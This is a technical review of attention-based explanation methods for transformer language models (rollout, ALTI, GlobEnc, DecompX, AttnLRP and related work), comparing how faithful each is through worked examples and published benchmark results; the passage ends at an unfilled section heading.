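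Prompting is a weak baseline here because the adapter had learned from 8,000 labeled sentences and the prompted model had seen no examples. Transfer also lowers performance more than Liang and colleagues suggest when they call the loss insignificant. In labeling names and dates, the adapter from Llama had an F1 score of 27.5% on Qwen2's maps, about half the 53.8% of Qwen2's own adapter. Adapters did better on parsing and on labeling parts of speech, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly encode syntax, not meaning.

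None of this explains a language model's own answers. The adapter produces its answer from the map without using the language model's answer. The parsing result shows that someone could recover a sentence's grammar from the map, but not that the model used that grammar to reach a particular answer.

Many questions can't be answered from grammar alone. "The film was good" and "The film was bad" have the same grammatical structure, but a model that classifies reviews should give them opposite labels. Grammar matters more for a question such as who bit whom in "the dog bit the man". Even then, a map that links "dog" to "bit" may only reflect the sentence's structure, which would be the same if the model had answered incorrectly.

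Showing that a model relies on syntactic attention requires an intervention. Sashida and colleagues selected the 10% of heads in GPT-2 XL that best tracked the link between words like "sat" and "chair" in "He sat on the chair", and the 10% that best tracked the link between "sat" and "on". They then made each selected head spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, but kept its weight on the first token unchanged to avoid disturbing the attention sink.

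On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the first change lowered the score by 4.7 percentage points and the second by 25.2. Both drops were larger than those from changing random heads, so these heads affect what the model predicts. But the second drop was about five times as large as the first, although both sets contained the same number of heads and tracked grammatical links. First-order attention averages all the heads together, so it can't distinguish the two sets.

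## Methods that correct the weights before combining them

First-order attention avoids rollout's collapse by leaving out most of the paths through the network. Other methods keep the paths and replace the attention weights along them with better estimates of what each token contributes. These estimates include parts of the network that rollout ignores, such as the value vectors, normalisation and the feed-forward blocks, and some also take account of the answer that the user wants explained. Most of the published comparisons with rollout date from 2022 to 2024 and used BERT or similar models. The results are no longer current, but they show which omissions harmed rollout's explanations most.

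### The size of what attention delivers

The simplest repair is to measure the vector that a head adds for a token instead of the weight alone. If x is the token's vector and f(x) is the result of passing it through the head's value and output matrices, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* defines the token's contribution as

‖α f(x)‖

where α is the attention weight and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. With several heads, the method adds up the vectors αf(x) before taking the length. Contributions that point in opposite directions then cancel, and a head that delivers little counts for little. Averaging the heads' weights, as rollout does, achieves neither.

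The lengths of f(x) range from 0.96 to 12.66 in the BERT head where they vary most. BERT's separator token often acts as an attention sink, and larger attention weights on it tend to go with shorter f(x) vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 992 Wikipedia passages). For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. Common words also tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), although both get similar attention weights.

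The paper compares this measure with raw attention weights, not with rollout. In a German-to-English translation model, the paper matched each English word to the German word with the highest score. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measure to the whole attention block. BERT adds attention's output to the old vector and then normalises the sum: it subtracts the average entry, divides by the standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. For a given standard deviation, these steps act on each token's part separately, so the parts still add up to the block's output, apart from a constant.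 The share of a position's new vector that comes from other tokens is then

r = ‖part from other tokens‖ / (‖part from other tokens‖ + ‖part from the token itself‖)

In BERT-base, r averaged 18.8%. Rollout's half-and-half mixing implies 48.6%, slightly less than half because tokens also attend to themselves. The residual connection explains most of the gap, since r was already 22.3% before Kobayashi and colleagues included normalisation. Individual values ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so a better constant than one half would still be wrong for many tokens.

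### ALTI and a worked example

Suppose a token gives a weight of 0.6 to a sink, 0.2 to a content word and 0.2 to itself. The three f(x) vectors are (0.1, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 1), so the weighted vectors are

- Sink: 0.6 × (0.1, 0) = (0.06, 0), with a length of 0.06
- Content word: 0.2 × (4, 3) = (0.8, 0.6), with a length of 1
- The token itself: 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.2), with a length of 0.2

If the token's old vector is (3, 3.8), the residual connection adds it to the token's own part, which becomes (3, 4), with a length of 5. If we ignore normalisation, the block's output is the sum of the parts, (3.86, 4.6).

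Length ignores direction, and a few very large entries can dominate it. For these reasons, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed a different measure for their method, ALTI. They split the block's output y into the same parts, and ask how close each part T_j lies to y:

d_j = ‖y − T_j‖₁

c_j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − d_j) / sum over all k of max(0, ‖y‖₁ − d_k)

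Here ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. ALTI then multiplies the tables of c across layers, as rollout does. It doesn't add an identity matrix, because each token's own part already includes its old vector.

In the example, ‖y‖₁ is 8.46. The content word's part is at a distance of 3.06 + 4 = 7.06 from y, and subtracting this from 8.46 gives 1.40. The same calculation gives 0.06 for the sink and 7.00 for the token itself. Dividing each result by their total, 8.46, gives the last row of the table.

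| Measure | Sink | Content word | The token itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Rollout's mixed weight | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Vector length, attention only | 4.8% | 79.4% | 15.9% |
| Vector length with the residual connection | 1.0% | 16.5% | 82.5% |
| ALTI | 0.7% | 16.5% | 82.7% |

Rollout gives the sink three times as much credit as the content word, even though the content word's vector is about 17 times as long as the sink's. This error compounds over layers. If the sink is the first token in a causal model, giving it 30% of the credit per layer leaves almost nothing for the other tokens after 32 layers, whereas giving it 1% would leave them about 73%.

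ALTI and the length measure nearly agree here because all the parts point roughly the same way as the output. If the content word's f(x) were (−4, −3), its share by length would still be 16.5%, but ALTI would give it zero, because its part would lie farther from the output than a vector of zeros does. The word would still change the output by the same amount, but in the opposite direction. Blanking it out could have a large effect, so ALTI is not always the more faithful of the two.

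It did much better in practice, though. Ferrando and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked tokens and measured how far the probability of the model's prediction fell, averaging over several amounts of deletion. A method counts as more faithful if the probability falls further. The table shows their results for BERT.

| Task | Rollout | Best gradient method | ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.074 | 0.223 | 0.317 |
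| Long film reviews | 0.090 | 0.214 | 0.308 |
| Business reviews | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.255 |
| Singular or plural verb | 0.108 | 0.317 | 0.372 |

Another table in the paper gives ALTI 0.221 for the business reviews. ALTI and rollout both combine layers by multiplication, so ALTI's gain comes from how it scores contributions within a layer. When Ferrando and colleagues instead multiplied the vector lengths from Kobayashi and colleagues' method across layers, the fall on short film reviews was 0.134, less than half of ALTI's.

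ALTI covers the model up to the last layer's vectors, but not the classifier that takes them as input. Like rollout, it gives the same scores whichever answer the user asks about.

### Adding the rest of the layer

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the length measure to the end of the layer by including the second residual connection and the second normalisation. It leaves out what the feed-forward block adds, because the block's nonlinear step prevents an exact split between tokens. The block still slightly affects the result through the standard deviation used in the second normalisation.

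They tested each addition on BERT models trained for three tasks, multiplying the resulting tables across layers each time. They compared the results with a gradient score for each token. To compute this score, they multiplied the gradient for the correct answer by the token's embedding, entry by entry, and took the length of the resulting vector. The table gives the average rank correlation with that score.

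| What the product contains | Film reviews | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half-and-half mixing (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured mixing | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, half-and-half mixing | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths with the actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same plus the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
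| The same plus both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

On film reviews, correcting both the value vectors and the mixing raises the correlation from −0.24 to 0.73. Correcting only the mixing raises it to 0.19, and correcting only the vectors raises it to 0.48. GlobEnc's further additions raise the combined result by another 0.04.

The fifth row shows that a more complete method is not necessarily better. The first normalisation is part of the network, but including it without the second made the scores about as bad as rollout's. The few very large entries in BERT's vectors may be responsible, if the first normalisation enlarges them and the second shrinks them again. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, so the problem seems to come from combining normalisation with vector lengths.

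Despite its agreement with gradients, GlobEnc also scored lower than all five gradient methods in the deletion test by Ferrando and colleagues on short film reviews. Its score of 0.174 was more than twice rollout's 0.074 but far below ALTI's.

Multiplying lengths has another flaw that better measurements within a layer can't fix. Suppose a token's content reaches the output along two paths, one carrying (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0). They cancel, but their lengths add up to 2. *DecompX* (2023) avoids this by carrying whole vectors through the network. At every position, it keeps a separate vector for each input token, passes each one through the layer, and adds up the vectors that come from the same token. It turns vectors into single numbers only at the end. It also includes the feed-forward blocks and the classifier, so a score can show that a token lowered the probability of a particular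 answer.

DecompX has to approximate the nonlinear step in the feed-forward block. It multiplies every token's part of an entry by the same ratio, the entry's value after the step divided by its value before. A simple version of this step sets negative entries to zero. If two tokens contribute 3 and −1, the total of 2 passes unchanged and so do the parts. If they contribute 1 and −3, the total of −2 becomes zero and so do both parts, even though removing the second token would raise the result from 0 to 1. *DecompX* compares its scores with those of GlobEnc and ALTI but not with rollout on raw attention weights.

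### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf made the map depend on the answer by a different route. As Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttnLRP*, their first method weighted attention by a combination of gradients and relevance scores, and a simpler one from 2021 dropped the relevance scores. For each layer, the simpler method uses

Â = I + average over heads of max(0, G ⊙ A)

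where G contains the gradient of the chosen answer's score with respect to each attention weight, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. Multiplying these matrices across layers gives the map.

Suppose the layer in the worked example is the last one, and the score of some answer is the first entry of the output. The gradient of the score with respect to each attention weight is then the first entry of that token's f(x), which is 0.1 for the sink, 4 for the content word and 0 for the token itself. Multiplying these gradients by the attention weights gives 0.06, 0.8 and 0, which is exactly what attention adds to the score from each token. Using the gradient therefore also takes the value vectors into account.

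For an answer whose score is minus the first entry, the products are −0.06, −0.8 and 0. The formula replaces the negative products with zero, so the map for that answer can't show that the content word lowered its score. Achtibat and colleagues make the same objection.

### Passing relevance back through the network

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, no longer relies on an attention graph at all. It belongs to a family called layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which starts with the answer's score and divides it among the inputs of each step, working backward and keeping the total constant as far as possible. If an entry of 10 is the sum of 6 and 4 and has a relevance of 5, its two inputs receive 3 and 2. Early versions for transformers applied such rules only inside the attention blocks, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*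 (2025) points out. AttnLRP covers the whole layer with a few more rules:

- At normalisation and at the nonlinear step of the feed-forward block, relevance passes through unchanged.
- Where the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each of the two gets half of the product's relevance.
- At the softmax, a token's attention score x_i receives x_i × (R_i − s_i × sum of all R), where s_i is the resulting attention weight and R_i is the relevance of that weight.

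The softmax rule doesn't preserve total relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input.

In the worked example, the content word's 0.8 splits into 0.4 for its value and 0.4 for its attention weight. The second 0.4 continues back through the softmax to the queries and keys, and so to any tokens that influenced where the model attended. Rollout, ALTI and GlobEnc treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can't credit those tokens for that influence.

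The equal split is a convention, and its result depends on how the factors are grouped. For a product of three numbers, splitting the relevance equally at each multiplication in (q × k) × v gives v half and the other two a quarter each. Grouping the same product as q × (k × v) gives q the half instead. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about disagreements between such rules and blank-out, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that the rules need to attribute relevance to positions too.

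Achtibat and colleagues compared these methods on two causal language models, LLaMa 2-7b and Mixtral 8x7b. For LLaMa 2, they replaced tokens with a neutral value, once starting from the top of each method's ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of model confidence. A random ranking scores about zero. For Mixtral, they took questions that the model had answered correctly and counted how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the marked answer. They treat this count as a test of plausibility, since the model may also have relied on other words.

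| Method | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, next word | Mixtral, top token in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 5% |
| Embedding × gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

Rollout did worse than chance on LLaMa 2, which means that the tokens it ranked highest mattered less than those it ranked lowest. One would expect this if the scores had drifted to the first token and its neighbors. Poor settings probably don't explain the result, because Achtibat and colleagues searched for good ones for the rollout methods. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, also failed, scoring −2.22 on next words.

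Most of the improvement over rollout comes from making attention depend on the answer. In next-word prediction, gradient weighting raises the score by 13.28 points, and AttnLRP adds another 1.14. The models date from 2023, so the sizes of these gaps may differ for current ones.

### Corrected weights in newer decoders

Two later studies used corrected weights in causal models, though neither set out to explain individual answers. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* used contributions resembling ALTI's for its five models with rotary encoding. With half-and-half mixing, the position profiles of these models were still 0.57 to 0.60 of the text's length away from gradient influence, so correcting for the vectors was not enough without measured mixing. In BERT, however, correcting for the vectors alone had helped a good deal. The two results are hard to compare because the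 BERT result concerns the ranking of tokens in single texts, while the later one concerns average influence by position.

Liang and colleagues also included the 2021 length measure in their map-recognition test, which assesses similarity between models, not faithfulness. The length measure scored higher than rollout on five of the six causal models (for example, 77.2% against 66.1% on Llama 3.2 3B) but lower on the smaller Qwen2 (18.5% against 27.9%).

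### How much of the success belongs to attention

Each of these corrections makes the scores reflect the network's computation more closely, but also makes them differ more from the attention weights. An attention weight is easy to interpret because it is the weight given to one position in an average that the model computes. An AttnLRP score results from several propagation rules, some of which are conventions, and a reader can't check it by looking at an attention map.

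The success of the corrected methods is therefore not evidence that attention weights explain anything on their own. If anything, it counts against the first premise, that the weights measure contribution well. In the GlobEnc experiment, replacing attention weights with vector lengths and changing nothing else raised the correlation on film reviews from −0.24 to 0.48, which would be surprising if that premise were true. Results for ALTI or AttnLRP don't support using a plain rollout map as an explanation.

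The learned weights may still contribute something useful. On LLaMa 2, multiplying gradients by attention weights worked far better than multiplying them by embeddings. But the first method also uses gradients from every layer, while the second uses only the gradient at the input, which tends to be noisy in deep networks. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which discarding learned attention patterns left performance unchanged or improved it, and they consider this consistent with the small share of mixing they measured. A more direct test would be to keep the value vectors and gradients, replace the learned attention weights in the formula with equal ones, and measure how much worse the scores become.

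## How well aggregated attention predicts which tokens matter

The third premise is that the tokens with the highest scores generally influence the output most. Rollout did worse than the corrected methods on tests of this, but its ranking could still be much better than a random one.

### How the tests work

One kind of test compares two rankings of the same tokens, one from the attention-based scores and one from blank-out or gradients. Abnar and Zuidema used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If d is the difference between a token's two ranks and there are n tokens,

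ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The table shows invented scores for "the key to the cabinets".

| | the | key | to | the | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Difference in rank | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so ρ is 1 − 132/120 = −0.10. Rollout ranks "key" and "cabinets" second and third, which is nearly right, but it scores the first "the" too high. Without that token, ρ would be 0.80, which shows how much one misranked token can change the correlation in a short text.

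Other tests remove words and measure how the model's answer changes. Sun describes the two most common measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, so a large drop supports the explanation. Sufficiency is how well the highlighted words preserve the prediction on their own. A deletion curve repeats the removal step by step. Suppose the model's probability for its original answer is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 as the highest-ranked words are removed first, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 as the lowest-ranked words are removed first. The averages are 0.3 and 0.7, and the method's score is the difference, 0.4.

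Removing words nearly always hurts a model, so these numbers mean little without a comparison. The usual one is a random ranking.

Researchers can also compare the highlighted words with words that people marked as important. If a method highlights four words, a person highlights three, and two are the same, the overlap is 2 out of 5 distinct words, or 0.4. This overlap measures plausibility, since people mark the words that would have convinced them.

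### The results from 2020

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. It had six layers with eight heads each, vectors of 128 numbers and no causal mask, and it was right 96% of the time. They added a marker to each sentence and gave the marker's final vector to the classifier, so the relevant scores are in the marker's row. The table shows the average correlation over 2,000 test sentences, with the standard deviation across sentences.

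| Compared with | Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 ± 0.27 | 0.10 ± 0.43 | −0.11 ± 0.49 | −0.09 ± 0.52 | 0.20 ± 0.45 | 0.29 ± 0.39 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 ± 0.26 | 0.38 ± 0.27 | 0.51 ± 0.26 | 0.62 ± 0.26 | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.71 ± 0.24 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.29 | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.70 ± 0.22 | 0.71 ± 0.22 | 0.70 ± 0.22 |
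| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 ± 0.33 | 0.16 ± 0.38 | −0.06 ± 0.42 | 0.00 ± 0.47 | 0.24 ± 0.40 | 0.46 ± 0.35 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 ± 0.31 | 0.27 ± 0.32 | 0.39 ± 0.32 | 0.47 ± 0.32 | 0.53 ± 0.32 | 0.54 ± 0.31 |
| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 ± 0.31 | 0.31 ± 0.34 | 0.54 ± 0.32 | 0.61 ± 0.28 | 0.60 ± 0.28 | 0.61 ± 0.28 |

The main evidence for rollout and flow is that in the last layer their correlations with blank-out are 0.71 and 0.70, against 0.29 for raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, a much simpler score, already reaches 0.69, so tracing attention through five more layers adds at most 0.02. When the comparison is with gradients instead of blank-out, rollout improves on first-layer raw attention by 0.01 and flow by 0.08.

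The correlations in the first column also depend heavily on the marker itself. In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity matrix, which halves the weight of every word in the marker's row and puts the marker at the top. The order of the words doesn't change, but the correlation with blank-out falls from 0.69 to 0.32. By layer 6, the identity matrices alone guarantee the marker only 1/64 of its own score. Some of rollout's steady rise from 0.32 to 0.71 may therefore come from the marker falling in the ranking rather than from better tracing of the words.

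The correlation also varies widely between sentences. With 2,000 sentences, the average of 0.71 is accurate to within about 0.01, but a user looks at one map at a time, and a sentence one standard deviation below the average has a correlation of only 0.47.

Abnar and Zuidema chose this favorable task because the verb must agree with its subject, so the relevant word is known in advance. This makes the maps easy to check, but most sentences then have only one or two words that matter, and the order of the rest is largely noise. Even on this task, the maps were not easy to interpret. In a sentence about an "article" on "systems", which the model classified correctly, both methods gave high scores to the subject and to the misleading plural noun. In a sentence that the model got wrong, they gave a high score to a noun that wasn't the subject, which Abnar and Zuidema suggest can explain the error.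 But the misleading noun scored highly in both sentences, so no one could have used its high score to predict the model's answer.

On a harder task, the correlations fell almost to zero. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 film-review snippets, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2. The first-layer correlation for raw attention was 0.12. With so few samples, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

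### Rollout in models that generate text

More recent tests cover models with a causal mask. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on six models from the Qwen2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models completed simple facts (such as the sport that LeBron James plays), filled in a word that depends on one much earlier in the text, and continued short encyclopedia entries.

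They used soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A soft test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets its embedding to zero, instead of deleting the top words. It then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. The table shows the logarithm of the ratio of each method's result to that of random scores, averaged over the six models, so zero means no better than random.

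| Method | Facts | Distant word | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Last-layer attention | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Embedding × gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Occlusion (a form of blank-out) | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Rollout did worse than random in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task. If the logarithm is natural, its average of 0.48 on the second task corresponds to about 1.6 times the random result, and occlusion's 3.01 to about 20 times. Eight of the ten methods have exactly the same scores for the two Gemma models in the second column, which looks like a copying error, so that column needs some caution. Noiser, the researchers' own method, adds noise to one embedding at a time, so it resembles the test on which it scores best.

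Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the half of the words that each method ranked highest and asked it to complete the fact. It succeeded 16% of the time with rollout's words, the lowest rate of all ten methods, compared with 31% for last-layer attention and 51% for occlusion. This tests whether the words are informative to another model, so it measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

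*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that in the soft tests, a method with higher average scores keeps more words and can look better for that reason alone. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while last-layer attention kept 17 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.052. Rollout scores sum to 1, so unless they are rescaled they keep about one token per text, which may partly explain rollout's poor results.

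Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen to give a fixed average. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34, into 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. They compared methods, though not rollout, across the whole range of averages on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. With this correction, last-layer attention beat random scores on sufficiency, by 0.49 to 0.43 on one model and 0.46 to 0.37 on the other. On comprehensiveness the two were about level, at 0.77 against 0.78 and 0.51 against 0.50. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models require that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

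A test that uses only the ranking avoids the problem of how many words a method keeps. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) ran deletion curves on three models that identify a cell's type from its active genes. Two were causal language models that read the gene names as text, ordered from most to least active. The third, scGPT, has no causal mask. Each score is the gap between the curve for removing the least relevant genes first and the curve for removing the most relevant first.

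| Method | Pythia 410M (causal) | Gemma 2 2B (causal) | scGPT (no mask) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |
| Rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |

Rollout is no better than a random ranking on the causal models but clearly better on scGPT, as expected if rollout drifts to the first token under a causal mask. The causal models also differ from scGPT in depth (24 and 26 layers against 12), training and input format, so the mask may not be the only cause. The drift explanation also doesn't fit Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' finding that relevance was concentrated on the genes at the start of the list in all the models. Given that concentration, a ranking that merely favored early positions should have beaten chance.

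Removing genes from a list creates unusual inputs, but the random ranking was tested the same way. AttnLRP also did well on the same models, so the test could distinguish a good ranking from a useless one. An earlier test on LLaMa 2 had the same safeguards, and there too rollout did worse than chance while AttnLRP did well. The third premise therefore looks false for rollout in causal language models, at least in those tested so far. These models are small by current standards, but larger ones usually have more layers, which should make the drift worse.

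### Averages of attention and the ICE evaluation

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) is the largest recent comparison with random words. It tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 examples from each of four English datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other (e-SNLI), and news topics (AG News).

For each text, they kept the top 20% of tokens and measured how much of the prediction survived. If s is the model's score for its original answer, the share that survives is

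(s for the kept tokens − s for an empty text) / (s for the full text − s for an empty text)

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive", and attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". These two words alone score 0.72 and an empty text scores 0.50, so their share of the increase over the empty text is 0.22/0.28, or 79%. They then repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of two words. If the chosen words do better than 46 of these sets, the win rate is 92%. A method no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

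They also tested two ways of handling the other 80% of the tokens. One deletes them. The other, called infill, replaces them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that would give away the label. In the example, using infill instead of deletion lowers the share from 79% to 39% and the win rate from 92% to 68%. The table lists attention's win rates in percent, with deletion first and infill second.

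| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
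| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The average win rate is 64% with deletion and 62% with infill, so attention tends to pick out useful words, but the results vary widely. Attention lost to random words in 4 of the 28 combinations with deletion and in 7 with infill. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, it won 86.4% of comparisons with one method and 42.6% with the other. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. In 5 of the 28 combinations, attention passes that threshold with only one of the two methods.

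Attention's win rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on the short reviews, it ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts. GPT-2 was also a poor classifier. With the standard prompt, it correctly labeled 52% of these reviews, which have two possible labels, and 31% of e-SNLI examples, which have three. A high win rate in these cases therefore means that attention identified the tokens behind what were mostly guesses. In other languages, attention's win rates with deletion ranged from 15.8% for GPT-2 on French reviews to 82.7% for Qwen on German reviews.

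In e-SNLI, annotators marked the words that justify each answer. Basu and Chakraborty compared attention's overlap with these words to its win rate, text by text, in three models. The correlations were 0.016, 0.033 and 0.016. With 350 to 460 texts per model, they could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14, but a strong link is very unlikely. Attention maps that matched people's choices were no more faithful than other maps, so a user can't identify the trustworthy maps by looking for sensible words. Sun studied other kinds of highlighting and even found some tension between comprehensiveness and agreement with people.

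None of these results cover rollout. Basu and Chakraborty average the attention weights over all layers and heads, which gives first-order attention, a tiny part of rollout in a deep model. The win rates in *ICE* are therefore somewhat encouraging only for people who use first-order attention.

Part of the variation may come from treating all heads alike. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note that the plain average works well for some models and badly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, a model states the distance of a player's shortest field goal, and the average gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token in the article. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

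score of a passage = sum over all layers and heads of (coefficient × attention to the passage)

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn AT2's coefficients by hiding random halves of the input from the model and fitting the scores to the change in its output. This takes about 64,000 of these ablations, but each new text then needs none. AT2 predicted the effects of hiding text about as well as methods that run many ablations for every text, even on Phi-3.5-mini. The attention weights therefore contain useful information that a plain average loses. AT2 has an advantage, though, because they trained and tested it on the same kind of ablation.

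### Problems with the yardsticks

A low score may result from the test itself, because the altered texts can be unlike anything in the training data. Replacing tokens with a placeholder, as blank-out does, can be worse than deleting them. When Basu and Chakraborty used a placeholder instead of deletion in 100 short reviews, attention's win rate for GPT-2 fell from 59.8% to 12.9%, even though the attention maps were the same. They concluded that masking makes such models produce degenerate outputs.

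Blank-out also misses redundant words. If a review calls a film both "awful" and "terrible", removing either one may change nothing, so both score near zero even though the model relies on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this by hiding random halves of the input, some of which include both words.

Gradients have a different weakness. They understate the effect of the words that make a model confident, and the error grows with the model's confidence. Suppose the words' contributions add up to 5, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.993, and one word contributes 6. Removing that word lowers the total to −1 and the probability to 0.27, a drop of 0.72. The sigmoid's slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 6 × 0.0066, or 0.04.

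Correlating attention with one of these measures therefore proves little. *Order in the Court* (2021) argues that rank correlation is an objective test only if the true ranking is known. Established methods also disagree with each other, especially on transformers. For two example texts in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the average Kendall's tau between methods was 0.01 and 0.05. If these methods don't agree with each other, it is unclear why attention should agree with any of them. In *ICE*, gradients did worse than random words in 14 of 28 cases with deletion, often because they picked words like "a" at the start of a sentence. In those cases, an attention map that matched the gradients perfectly would also have done worse than random words.

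Madsen and colleagues offer a clearer standard with their two conditions for faithfulness, which they call agreement and validity. If Δ is the measured change in the answer's score after an intervention and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, agreement requires that

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for some chosen tolerance ξ. Validity requires that training prepared the model for the intervention. Gradients fail on agreement when the intervention is as large as removing a word, and blank-out and similar tests usually fail on validity.

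Rollout can't meet the agreement condition as it stands, because it doesn't predict the size of an effect. It could give "key" a score of 0.25 whether removing "key" lowers the answer's score by 0.1 or by 10. Rescaling the scores would not be enough, because removing "cabinets" should make "singular" more likely, and a score that is never negative can't predict a change in that direction. At best, rollout could meet the weaker condition that higher scores go with larger effects in either direction. The tests in this section roughly check that weaker condition, mostly with interventions that fail on validity.

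It is easier to make blank-out tests valid during training than afterwards. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, to fill in randomly hidden tokens, so it has seen hidden tokens throughout training. Its attention is also causal between blocks of text. Blank-out would be a fairer test of rollout on such a model, because a poor match could not be attributed to unfamiliar inputs.

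## A test on implied meaning in mental-health text

In most tests of attention scores, the text contains the words that determine the answer, such as "gorgeous" in a film review. *P-ReMIS* (Oram and Bhattacharyya, 2025) uses a harder task, in which a model reads a mental-health post and judges what its writer feels or takes for granted. A later version, the PRiME benchmark, also includes attention maps of five models, which showed no links between a post and what it implies. But the experiment can't show whether the maps missed the models' reasoning or the models did little reasoning.

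### Implicature and presupposition

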